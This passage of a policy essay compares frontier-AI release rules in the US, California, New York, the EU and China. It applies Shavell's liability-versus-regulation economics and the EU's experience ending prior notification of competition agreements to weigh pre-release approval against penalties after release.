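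The White House chose not to publish the framework, although Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) pointed out that only the benchmark and the thresholds are classified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy because much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. Five Democratic senators wrote to ask what standards the government was using.

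Protect Democracy requested the text of the US AI evaluation framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government responded within two weeks with 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders did not know who had access to it or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

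On 30 September the White House added a second arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, promising independent audits, internal controls on what their models can do, and a board-level committee to review progress. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. The federal government thus runs a self-regulatory scheme with no sanctions, but it has also shown it is willing to take a model away from its users overnight.

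### Is it voluntary?

The administration has described its approach consistently. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". Officials refer to the "voluntary framework", and *Baffling* (Forlini, 2026) also describes the process as optional for companies. In September Trump praised developers for their "tremendous self-policing".

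Critics think the framework is no longer voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one, because the government now sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and influences the release date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wrote of an "ad hoc licensing regime" while Fable was still offline. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model is a security risk. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), even a source familiar with the discussions said the framework depended on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

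The administration is right on a strict definition, because a developer could ignore the federal framework and launch tomorrow without breaking any rule in it. But the critics have a good case about incentives. *Certified Safe* claims that a power to recall products amounts to a power to approve them, and the events of June 2026 are the best evidence so far for that claim. Commerce used its recall power once, and two weeks later a competitor held back a finished product because officials asked it to.

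Still, the sequence does not fully support the Center for American Progress's conclusion. OpenAI described the request as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government, and it might have agreed without Anthropic's example. The controls also do not look like a penalty for refusing to cooperate, since Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before launch. Conner suspects retaliation over Anthropic's separate dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", but concedes that another administration might have acted the same way against Mythos. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI declined a request and launched anyway, which would have shown how voluntary the process is.

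### The dispute over legal authority

The government never published its order to Anthropic or the legal basis for it. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs an export licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials have sent these "is-informed" letters fairly often to American chip companies, usually about particular customers in China. They had never sent one that covered every foreigner, including those living in the United States. If Commerce relied on this power, it would have had to explain how a technique for finding software flaws related to weapons of mass destruction.

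The Center for American Progress sees a stark contradiction between the export controls and the executive order in which Trump disclaimed mandatory licensing. The contradiction is political but probably not legal. Section 3(c) of the order provides only that "nothing in this section" authorises a licensing requirement. It limits how officials may read that section but does not affect their powers under other statutes, and export control is already a licensing system. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

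Protect Democracy stresses that the government has identified no statute behind the framework, and Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. The administration can answer that officials need no special statute to test a model that its owner offers them, but this holds only if the offer is voluntary. If a company shares its model because it fears an export-control letter, the legality of the arrangement depends on whether Commerce could lawfully send the letter. Anthropic complied at once and the controls ended within three weeks, so a court had little time to decide that question.

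### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessment and the role of any outside evaluators. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger of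 death or serious injury. It also sends the office regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, which the federal process largely does not cover because it focuses on release.

In California, the developer decides whether its frontier AI model is fit for release, without needing state approval. It publishes its reasons and can launch the model the same day. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including false statements about catastrophic risk.

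California's act requires a weaker form of self-assessment than EU competition law does. Developers must have a safety framework, but they decide how much risk is too much, and they can change the framework if they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer with a permissive framework could release a dangerous model and still comply with the act by describing the danger honestly. The act adds to self-regulation by barring companies from quietly ignoring their own frameworks.

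New York nearly went further than California. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could have failed that test however candid it was. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act, which applies from 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

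OpenAI wants this convergence to continue. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wants states including California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws so that Congress can adopt the result as a national standard, according to Gao. Anthropic opposes any federal law that would override the states' rules with weaker ones. So both companies can accept the state model of disclosure, though Anthropic also wants compulsory testing and independent evaluation.

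### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. All developers of these models must provide some documentation, and those whose models carry "systemic risk" have stricter duties. The act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the act has no revenue test, so it can cover smaller developers than California's rules do.

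A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Many models will meet it during training, long before release. The developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. This resembles an application for negative clearance under the old competition rules, except that the developer can proceed without waiting for an answer.

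The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. A code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers that sign it write a safety framework, use it to decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable, and give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally by launch. The AI Office reads the report but does not approve the model for release.

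The act therefore requires developers to provide information but not to wait for approval before release, and its sanctions come afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is roughly the design the EU adopted for restrictive agreements in 2004 after forty years of approving them individually, although it never had such an approval period for AI models.

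### China

China comes closest to requiring prior approval. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers almost any general chatbot. Companies that use a model internally or for research, without offering it to the public in China, are exempt.

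In China, a company assesses its own model and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials also test the model themselves and can require the company to fix it. Although the process is called "filing", the company must wait for the national office to accept the filing before it can properly launch the model.

China's assessment focuses less on the dangers that worry Washington. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued technical requirements that list 31 risks, starting with content that threatens state power or national unity and including discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of privacy. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company must also show that the model refuses enough of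 the questions it should refuse and does not refuse too many harmless ones. American developers have no concrete public criteria like these, but a model could meet them and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

Services built on a model that has already gone through the filing process follow a lighter track. A company that connects its shopping app to a filed model through an API registers with the provincial office instead of repeating the whole assessment. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services, and local offices had registered another 105 applications. Officials have already examined the model, so they spend less time on each product that uses it, which is similar to the reasoning behind a categorical exemption. The company must still notify them before it launches.

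A company that breaks the rules may face a warning, an order to correct the problem or a suspension of its service, as well as penalties under China's data and cybersecurity laws.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Who decides on release | Must release wait? | Are the criteria public? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | The developer; the NSA director decides whether a model is covered | No legal duty, though OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at officials' request | No: the benchmark is classified and the framework was unpublished in mid-October 2026 | None in the order |
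| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | The Commerce Department | Access stops until Commerce lifts the controls or grants a licence | No | Civil and criminal penalties under export law |
| California | The developer | No, but it must publish its report by launch | The duties are public; each developer sets and publishes its own risk limits | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | The developer | No | As in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
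| European Union | The developer, subject to later review by the Commission | No, but it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold | Yes, in broad terms | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall |
| China, new public model | The internet regulator, after the company's own assessment | Yes, until the regulator accepts the filing | Largely, through published technical requirements | Correction order or suspension, and penalties under other laws |
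| China, service built on a filed model | The provincial office, which registers the service | Yes, until registration | Largely | As for a new model |

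## When checking beforehand does better than penalties afterwards

California and the EU let a developer release a model on its own judgement and can penalise it later if that judgement was wrong, while China makes the developer wait for approval. Economists have compared the two approaches for decades, usually with factories and hazardous chemicals in mind. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that should determine which to use: who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing the harm could pay for it, whether that party would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

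Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability, under which people pay for the harm they do, with safety regulation, under which they must meet a standard before they may act. Most of his argument also applies to prior approval, which likewise takes effect before anyone gets hurt, although officials could enforce a safety standard through spot checks instead.

### Shavell's four factors

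People often know more about their own risks than officials do. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of someone who cuts down a tree in the backyard and hits a neighbour's garage. No authority could have estimated the danger from that particular tree, so it makes sense to let the person cutting it down decide and make them pay for any damage. But officials may have better information about risks to health or the environment, which take medical or ecological expertise to assess.

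Developers and governments each know things about the risks of frontier models that the other may not. The developer knows how it trained the model and has usually tested it more than anyone else. The government may know which hostile groups want to misuse it, and the US government's hacking benchmark is classified.

The second factor is ability to pay. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could cause more harm than its assets would cover. According to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), such a company has too little reason to be careful and too much reason to engage in the risky activity. A developer with €10 billion in assets has no more financial reason to avoid a €200 billion disaster than a €10 billion one.

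Companies can also escape a lawsuit if the harm is hard to trace, appears years later, or is spread so thinly that no victim finds it worth suing. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that courts sometimes cannot establish causation even in controlled medical settings, and predicts that it will be harder for autonomous AI systems unless developers document their work thoroughly. This concern is strongest for models with published weights, because the developer has no record of how people used them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs that may help an investigator trace an attack.

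Legislatures can also rule out some lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes rewarding developers who join a private oversight scheme by shielding them from tort claims (private lawsuits for damages) over users' misuse of their models. They would remain liable under statutes and for harm from their own use of the models. In Shavell's terms, the shield reduces the chance of a successful claim over misuse to zero, so the scheme's rules would have to prompt all the caution that the threat of those claims otherwise would.

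Liability has an advantage in administrative costs, because courts become involved only when something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to check everybody. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* concludes that lawsuits are therefore better for very unlikely events. But when lawsuits do happen, getting one dollar to a victim costs a dollar or more in legal and other expenses, by the estimates Shavell cites. An AI catastrophe might be very unlikely, but low administrative costs are little help if the company responsible can pay only a small part of the damage.

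Shavell's 1983 model puts most of this into a formula. A company spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as it spends more. An accident causes harm *h*. Society wants the company to minimise the total of its spending and the expected harm:

*x + p(x)h*

Under liability, a company with assets *y* and a probability *q* of being sued minimises a smaller total:

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

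The company therefore acts as if the harm were no larger than its assets, then discounts that amount by its chance of escaping a lawsuit. Regulation avoids this problem, but the regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard suited to the average. As a result, safe companies spend too much on care and dangerous ones spend too little.

In Shavell's numerical example, a company that spends *x* dollars on care has an accident with probability *e*^(−0.1*x*), and the harm an accident would cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000 across companies. The best uniform standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care.

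| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best standard if liability also applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the last row, the threat of a lawsuit would lead even the most dangerous company to spend only about $80, so adding liability to the standard changes nothing. In the other two rows, combining liability with a lower standard works better than using either alone, because the more dangerous companies exceed the standard to protect themselves. A regulator that can rely on penalties can therefore require less beforehand, but in this model it should drop the standard entirely only if every company could pay damages in full and would certainly be sued.

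Shavell then considered the case where all the companies pose the same danger and only the regulator knows how great it is. Regulation gains an advantage if the danger is much greater than the companies believe, but if it is much smaller, liability alone already makes them careful enough. He assumed that the regulator could not tell the companies what it knew, perhaps because the information was too technical. Secrecy could have the same effect with AI, since a developer cannot take precautions against a threat described only in a classified file.

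### The deterrence condition

A company that cares only about money refrains from breaking the law when its gain is smaller than the probability of detection times the penalty it can actually pay:

*gain < probability of detection × the lower of the penalty and what the company can pay*

Suppose a glue manufacturer would make an extra €20 million by secretly fixing prices with its rivals, and the authorities catch one such agreement in five. The fine would have to exceed €100 million to deter it. But EU fines cannot exceed 10% of a company's turnover in the preceding year, a limit that the ECBA, an association of criminal defence lawyers, mentions while criticising the fines as draconian. If the manufacturer's turnover is €600 million, its fine cannot exceed €60 million, so the expected fine is at most €12 million and the manufacturer will fix prices. If the authorities caught two agreements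 in five, that maximum would rise to €24 million, enough to deter it. Customers' claims for damages would add to the deterrent.

Suppose an AI developer has assets of €10 billion. It would earn €500 million more by releasing a model today than by working on safeguards for another three months. Releasing it today carries a 2% chance of a disaster costing €200 billion, which the safeguards would prevent. The expected harm is €4 billion, eight times the developer's gain.

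If the disaster happens, there is a 60% chance that a court holds the developer responsible. It would then lose everything it has, so its expected payment is 2% × 60% × €10 billion, or €120 million. The developer releases the model. Even if courts always held it responsible, its expected payment would be only €200 million. Higher damages would make no difference because the developer could not pay them.

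Penalties after release are still an option, because the law can punish a release without adequate safeguards whether or not it leads to a disaster. If inspectors detect 30% of such releases and the fine is €2 billion, the expected fine is €600 million and the developer waits. It can afford the fine, so its limited assets no longer matter. Under competition law, the Commission already fines companies for unlawful agreements without having to show how much customers lost. For AI, inspectors would need to recognise inadequate safeguards in a model that had not yet harmed anyone.

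The fine also has to be large enough. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €15 billion faces a maximum fine of €450 million. The gain in this example is €500 million, so the fine would not cancel it even if detection were certain. The Commission's power to withdraw the model would matter more, because it could take away much of the gain.

Compulsory insurance is another possible answer to limited assets. Some governments already require minimum assets or insurance for activities such as driving, construction and handling hazardous waste, as Shavell notes in later work. Insurers that can see how careful companies are will charge careless ones more, giving those companies a reason to take more care. If insurers cannot see this, full cover makes companies careless, so insurers usually offer only partial cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues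 that if AI developers' insurers prove very effective at reducing certain harms, this is a reason to extend developers' liability for those harms. However, an insurer would need much the same testing expertise as a regulator. And if the law required insurance before release, a developer would need an insurer to agree to cover it before it could launch.

Liability for negligence also gives a company no reason to do less of a risky activity, because a company that takes the care a court expects pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Shavell extends this point to other conduct that courts find hard to assess, such as research and development. A developer could test each model properly and still release too many. Approving releases one at a time would not solve this problem either, if each application met the standard.

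### Models of the EU reform

The EU's decision to end notification led economists to study this choice in competition law. Barros (2003), in *Looking behind the Curtain*, examined the reform's effects the year before it came into force. Frédéric Loss, Estelle Malavolti, Thibaud Vergé and Fabian Bergès-Sennou found an economic justification in how accurately the authority judges cases.

Bergès-Sennou, Loss and colleagues (2002), in *Modernisation de la politique communautaire de concurrence*, argued that a better understanding of markets could justify moving from prior control to investigating afterwards. Prior control, such as notification, is better for society when the authority's analysis is not precise enough, but investigating afterwards becomes better as its decisions become more accurate. Loss, Malavolti and colleagues (2005), in *European Competition Policy Modernization*, stated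 the result in terms of the probability that the authority makes a mistake, and they reached the same conclusion in the version published in 2008.

Giving an authority a veto over every agreement may make sense even if the authority is unreliable, because fines large enough to deter harmful agreements may also deter beneficial ones. Suppose both kinds of agreement earn companies between €5 million and €20 million. To deter all the harmful agreements, the expected fine for a harmful agreement must exceed €20 million. To avoid deterring beneficial ones, the expected fine for those, which arises only from official mistakes, must stay below €5 million.

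An authority that misjudges 5% of the agreements it examines can deter harmful agreements without deterring beneficial ones. If it examines half of all agreements and fines offenders €60 million, the expected fine is €28.5 million for a harmful agreement and €1.5 million for a beneficial one. If it misjudges 30%, the expected fine is €21 million for a harmful agreement and €9 million for a beneficial one, so some companies abandon beneficial agreements. Halving the fine would protect these companies but would not deter the most profitable harmful agreements. With this range of profits, no fine achieves both aims once the authority misjudges more than 20% of cases. Under notification, a company with a beneficial agreement risks a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken fine, so it still has reason to apply.

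This theory fits the history quite well, since the Council ended notification after four decades of decisions had clarified the law. It also supports prior review of frontier models for now, because no authority has had that much practice with them. But the same inexperience means a reviewer would approve many dangerous models. Officials may also judge better after release, when they can study real incidents and the work of outside researchers. If their accuracy improves greatly once a model is in use, the case for waiting until after release is stronger, provided the harm done in the meantime is tolerable.

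*Fighting cartels* also models Regulation 1/2003, and measures its effectiveness by how far companies comply and how often the Commission errs. In principle, the Commission can achieve full compliance, where companies meet the conditions for an exception and the Commission makes no errors. But the model also has an equilibrium in which no company complies, so the absence of notification does not by itself determine whether companies obey the law.

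### Blocking the harmless and clearing the harmful

Prior review can go wrong by blocking something harmless or clearing something harmful. How much each kind of error matters depends on what share of cases are harmful.

Suppose a regulator reviews 1,000 model releases. It blocks 90% of the harmful ones and mistakenly blocks 10% of the harmless ones. Each harmful release would cost society €100 million, and each blocked harmless release costs €5 million in lost benefits.

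| Harmful releases among the 1,000 | Harmful releases blocked | Harmless releases blocked | Harm avoided | Benefits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 on average | 99.9 on average | €90 million | about €500 million |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | €900 million | €495 million |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | €9 billion | €450 million |

With these figures, review is worthwhile if more than about five or six releases in every 1,000 are harmful. It is worthwhile in the middle row, even though the regulator blocks 11 harmless models for every harmful one. Developers would have many legitimate complaints, and the public would never see the nine disasters the regulator prevented.

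If each harmful release would cost €10 billion instead, review would be worthwhile even if only about one release in 18,000 were harmful. People who disagree about licensing frontier models may therefore agree on how accurate the tests are and how few models are dangerous, and disagree only on how bad the worst case could be. Evidence from ordinary releases does little to settle that question.

The real alternative to prior review is a system of penalties, rather than doing nothing, as the table assumes. If penalties deter eight of the ten harmful releases in the middle row without discouraging any harmless ones, the remaining two cost €200 million. Under prior review, one harmful release gets through and the regulator blocks 99 harmless ones, at a total cost of €595 million, so penalties are better. If penalties deter only three of the ten, the other seven cost €700 million and prior review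 is better.

The 2008 version of *European competition policy modernization*, by Loss and colleagues, also includes categories in its model. It favours block exemptions for agreements expected to do a great deal of good, and a blacklist, meaning an automatic ban, for those expected to do a great deal of harm. Individual examination is worth the expense mainly for agreements between these extremes, where officials cannot tell in advance whether an agreement will do good or harm.

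### Why the EU kept prior control of mergers

The Council ended notification for agreements but not for mergers. The reform covered only non-merger cases, as the law firm WilmerHale explained in its bulletin *Council of the European Union Adopts New Procedural Regulation* (2002). On 1 May 2004, notification of agreements ended and a revised Merger Regulation took effect, so the EU adopted opposite procedures for two branches of competition law on the same day.

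Companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission and wait for clearance before completing it, a wait that notification under Regulation 17 did not impose. Companies that complete the merger too early can be fined. Under the main test, the rule applies if the companies' combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in turnover in the EU. The Commission normally has 25 working days for a first examination and another 90 if it has serious doubts.

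Mergers are treated differently mainly because they permanently change the structure of a market. If two companies have agreed on prices, the Commission can order them to stop, and they can compete again the next day. If they have merged, within a year they may have closed a factory, dismissed one of the two sales teams and combined their computer systems. A court can order the merged company to sell a division, but it cannot easily recreate the lost rival.

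Suppose an unlawful agreement costs customers €10 million a year and the authorities end it after three years, for a total of €30 million. A merger that raises prices by the same amount and that nobody can reverse costs them €200 million over twenty years, even if the authorities notice the mistake just as quickly. Shavell's four factors do not include reversibility, but it strongly affects the choice between checking beforehand and penalties afterwards, because detecting a violation is much less useful if nobody can then correct it.

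Mergers are also easier to review beforehand. The Commission receives a few hundred notifications a year, far fewer than the tens of thousands of agreements that once overwhelmed it. A merger has a clear date, and the companies often announce it publicly. They have reason to want a decision before they merge, because a forced sale later could cost them much more than a few months' delay.

In its *Towercast* judgment of March 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national authority can examine a completed merger that fell below the notification thresholds, if the merger may be an abuse of a dominant position. EU law thus combines prior approval for large mergers with the possibility of still challenging small ones afterwards. This resembles Shavell's model, in which regulation and liability often work better together than alone.

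### Which of the two a model release resembles

Publishing a model's weights is more like a merger than an agreement between companies, because nobody can undo it by recalling the copies. If the model could cause a disaster, a fine afterwards would not remove the danger or cover the damage.

A release through the developer's own servers is closer to an agreement, because the developer can switch the model off. But an unlawful agreement usually does its harm gradually, through higher prices, so an authority that stops it after three years still prevents later harm. An attacker might need a model for only an afternoon, so the power to stop the service protects against this kind of danger only if the authority can use it in time.

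Anderljung and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and escape detection, and that new techniques can make a model more capable after release. Among server releases, the first model with a new and poorly understood ability therefore most resembles a merger. A minor update to a familiar model is more like an ordinary agreement, particularly if the developer monitors how people use it and can restore the old version. Releases are also far more frequent than large mergers, at least if each update counts, so applying merger procedure to all of them could recreate the backlog that made Regulation 17 unworkable.

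### Delay and false assurance

The most serious objection to prior review is that delay can also lead to deaths. If a harmless model would help doctors prevent ten deaths a day, holding it back for a two-month review would lead to about 600 more deaths. Officials tend to hear more about their mistaken approvals than about their delays, because the victims of a dangerous product can often be identified, while nobody can name the patients whom earlier approval would have saved.

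Delay is costly partly because it affects every harmless release, including those the regulator correctly approves. In the earlier example with ten harmful models among 1,000, prior review saved about €400 million more than it lost. If each release also has to wait 30 days, at a cost of €50,000 a day, the total cost for the 891 harmless models that pass is about €1.3 billion. This is more than the cost of the mistaken refusals, and it turns the overall gain into a loss. A shorter review might be better even if it missed a few more harmful models.

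In cybersecurity, delaying a model's release for review can leave people exposed to the danger the review is meant to prevent. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that AI tools for finding software flaws could help defenders more than attackers, provided the defenders can find and fix the flaws first. If a regulator holds back a model while criminals use a comparable one from elsewhere, it has mainly delayed the repairs. Giving trusted defenders early access reduces this problem, but only for the organisations chosen, and a small hospital may have to wait for the general release.

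Approval can also make people less careful. Customers may take it as a guarantee, and a developer may stop looking for problems once it has passed the official test. Developers and government staff tested Claude Fable 5 together before its launch, yet officials found reason to restrict access within weeks. A certificate issued at launch would not have changed the model or made the later jailbreak less effective.

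How well prior approval works depends heavily on whether it protects the developer from later penalties. Shavell observed that companies that meet regulatory requirements generally remain liable for the harm they cause. In his model this is usually desirable because it gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed the minimum. If approval ended liability, a developer that discovered a new danger after approval would have less financial reason to report it. Keeping liability avoids that problem but makes approval less valuable to the developer, which would have to wait for approval and still not know whether it was safe from a lawsuit.

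## Enforcement capacity

Prior review also takes up reviewers' time. When the European Commission proposed to end notification in 1999, it argued that its officials could then concentrate on the most serious violations, and expected the number of decisions prohibiting agreements to "increase substantially". The number the Commission itself issues has hardly changed since. A much larger share of these decisions now concerns cartels, in which competitors secretly fix prices or divide up customers, but most of that shift came before notification ended.

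### A caseload that companies chose

Between 1988 and 1998, notifications made up 58% of the Commission's new cases and complaints another 29%. Officials opened only 13% on their own initiative, mostly after someone passed them information informally. Only 6% of closed cases ended in a formal decision.

By the late 1990s the European Commission was sending 150 to 200 comfort letters a year. At that rate, clearing the 37,450 cases that had accumulated by 1967 would have taken about two centuries. The Commission credited block exemptions with considerably reducing new filings. It also had few investigators. A 1998 count, which it advised readers to treat with great caution, put 153 in Brussels, including those working on mergers, and about 1,222 in the national competition authorities.

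Companies chose which agreements to notify, and cartels did not notify theirs, so officials spent most of their time on agreements that were probably harmless. This helps explain why they prohibited only nine notified agreements that nobody had complained about. They also rarely used their power to end a notifying company's protection from fines.

The benefit of moving staff from notified agreements to cartel investigations depends on how good the authority's leads are. Suppose an authority can check 100 notified agreements in the time it needs for five cartel investigations, and one notified agreement in 100 is harmful. If two of the five investigations uncover a cartel, moving the staff doubles the number of harmful agreements found, from one to two. If only one investigation in ten succeeds, the staff uncover half a cartel on average, less than the one harmful agreement they would have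 found by checking notifications. A cartel usually does more harm than a badly drafted joint venture, which favours the move, but an authority without informants or complaints could still end up worse off.

### Decisions before and after 2004

Between May 2004 and August 2024, the European Commission adopted 225 decisions that either found a violation or accepted binding promises from companies, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). It imposed more than €42 billion in fines, of which the EU courts upheld about €37 billion. It also estimated that its interventions between 2012 and 2021 saved customers €50 billion to €87 billion. These figures include cases the Commission might also have brought under the old system.

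Steppe and colleagues counted 121 prohibition decisions in a 16-year period before the reform and 127 in a 16-year period after it. The European Commission's *Report on the functioning of Regulation 1/2003* (2009) counted cartel decisions separately. The annual rates below are derived from these two sources.

| Decisions by the Commission | Period | Number | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prohibition decisions | 1988–1999 | 80 | 6.7 |
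| | 2000–2003 | 41 | 10.3 |
| | 2007–2022 | 127 | 7.9 |
| Cartel decisions | 1990–1999 | 18 | 1.8 |
| | January 2000–April 2004 | 27 | 6.2 |
| | May 2004–March 2009 | 34 | 6.9 |
| | May 2004–December 2022 | 112 | 6.0 |

Cartel decisions more than tripled, but nearly all of the increase came while companies could still notify their agreements. Cartels made up somewhat over a quarter of the Commission's prohibition decisions in the 1990s, about 60% from 2000 to April 2004, and 69% from then until the end of 2022.

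Outside cartels, the Commission reported 27 decisions in the first five years of the new system, against 17 in the four years before it. This comparison makes the reform look better than it should, because the earlier figure covers only prohibitions, while the later one covers all final decisions on substance. The later figure presumably includes the 13 decisions in which the Commission accepted binding promises. If so, excluding them leaves 14, fewer than the 17 before the reform.

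National authorities issued 931 prohibition decisions under EU competition law between 2007 and 2022, more than seven times as many as the European Commission. If the 1998 staff count is roughly right, that is about what one would expect from the size of their staff. But they would have brought some of these cases anyway under national law. Before 2004, a national authority could often deal with a cartel under its own country's law alone. Regulation 1/2003 required it to apply EU law as well if the cartel affected trade between member states.

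The reform also did not make the Commission quick. Its decisions took four and a half years on average, measured from the first investigative step or formal complaint. Of the 169 lawyers Steppe and colleagues asked, two thirds said proceedings lasted longer than they would like, and only 6% thought the length appropriate. Some pointed to Microsoft, whose market had changed considerably by the time the Commission reached its decisions. If an investigation into a frontier model took that long, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times before it ended.

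### Other explanations for the rise in cartel cases

The 2002 version of the leniency programme is an obvious alternative explanation. Of the 112 cartel decisions up to 2022, 91 began with a confession, which gives officials documents and witnesses they would otherwise spend months looking for. Ending notification may have left officials more time to follow up these confessions, but it gave cartel members no new reason to confess.

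Settlements may have raised the number of cases from 2008 onwards. A company that admits taking part in a cartel gets 10% off its fine, and the Commission can write a shorter decision, about 30 pages on average instead of 159. It settled 40 cartel cases. The new search powers, the enlargement of 2004 and a change in staff numbers may also have raised the number of cases.

The European Commission acknowledged that it was difficult to separate the reform's effects from those of other changes at the time. It also said that its officials had begun moving from notifications to serious violations before May 2004 because they knew the reform was coming. If so, the reform contributed to the increase between 2000 and 2004, and comparing the periods before and after May 2004 understates its effect. But the new leniency rules date from the same years, so we cannot tell from the timing how much each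 contributed.

A causal estimate would need a comparison group, meaning similar authorities that kept notification over the same years. Suppose authorities that abolished it went from 10 cartel decisions a year to 16, while those that kept it went from 10 to 14. The estimated effect would be two decisions a year:

*(16 − 10) − (14 − 10) = 2*

The European Commission has no close counterpart to compare it with. Its own cases on abuse of a dominant position, for which companies never needed an exemption, may be a poor comparison because the same department also handled cases on restrictive agreements, and officials freed from notifications could have moved to either. National notification systems are more promising if countries ended theirs in different years. Researchers would also need to know how many officials there were, how many hours they spent on each kind of case, and when each country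 changed its leniency rules.

Counting decisions would be a poor measure of success, because an authority that deterred companies from forming cartels would have fewer to prosecute. A better measure would be how many cartels were operating and for how long, but nobody can observe that directly.

### What notifications told the Commission

After 2004, officials had to find out for themselves what companies had once told them about their markets, partners and contract terms. The Commission had rarely investigated whole sectors since 1962, but in the five years after the reform it investigated media, energy, retail banking, business insurance and pharmaceuticals. By 2009, about half its decisions came from investigations that officials had opened without a confession from a cartel member, while in the 1990s own-initiative cases had made up only about 15% of new cases. These percentages are not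 directly comparable, since one is a share of decisions and the other a share of new cases, but together with the sector inquiries they suggest that officials had become more active.

The Commission's open cases fell from 943 in 2000 to 225 in 2007, but part of the fall was automatic, because every pending notification lapsed on 1 May 2004.

The Commission now rarely examines openly made agreements whose legality is debatable, such as joint ventures and distribution contracts. From May 2004 to the end of 2022, it adopted 57 decisions on agreements other than cartels, about three a year for the whole EU. Companies used to notify it of thousands of such agreements. The figures don't show whether nearly all of them are lawful, as the Commission assumed, or whether it no longer detects the ones that aren't.

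Complaints have only partly filled the gap. Formal complaints led to 30 of the 215 decisions Steppe and colleagues examined. Prohibitions that began with a formal complaint took 6.8 years on average, compared with 4.2 years when officials opened the case themselves.

### Diagnostic tests: from self-declaration to review

The EU moved in the opposite direction with in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples taken from the body, such as blood or urine. Under a 1998 directive, manufacturers of most tests declared for themselves that their products met the legal requirements. Regulation 2017/746, which applied from May 2022, requires an outside reviewer to certify most tests before sale. These reviewers, called notified bodies, are mostly private firms that national authorities have approved.

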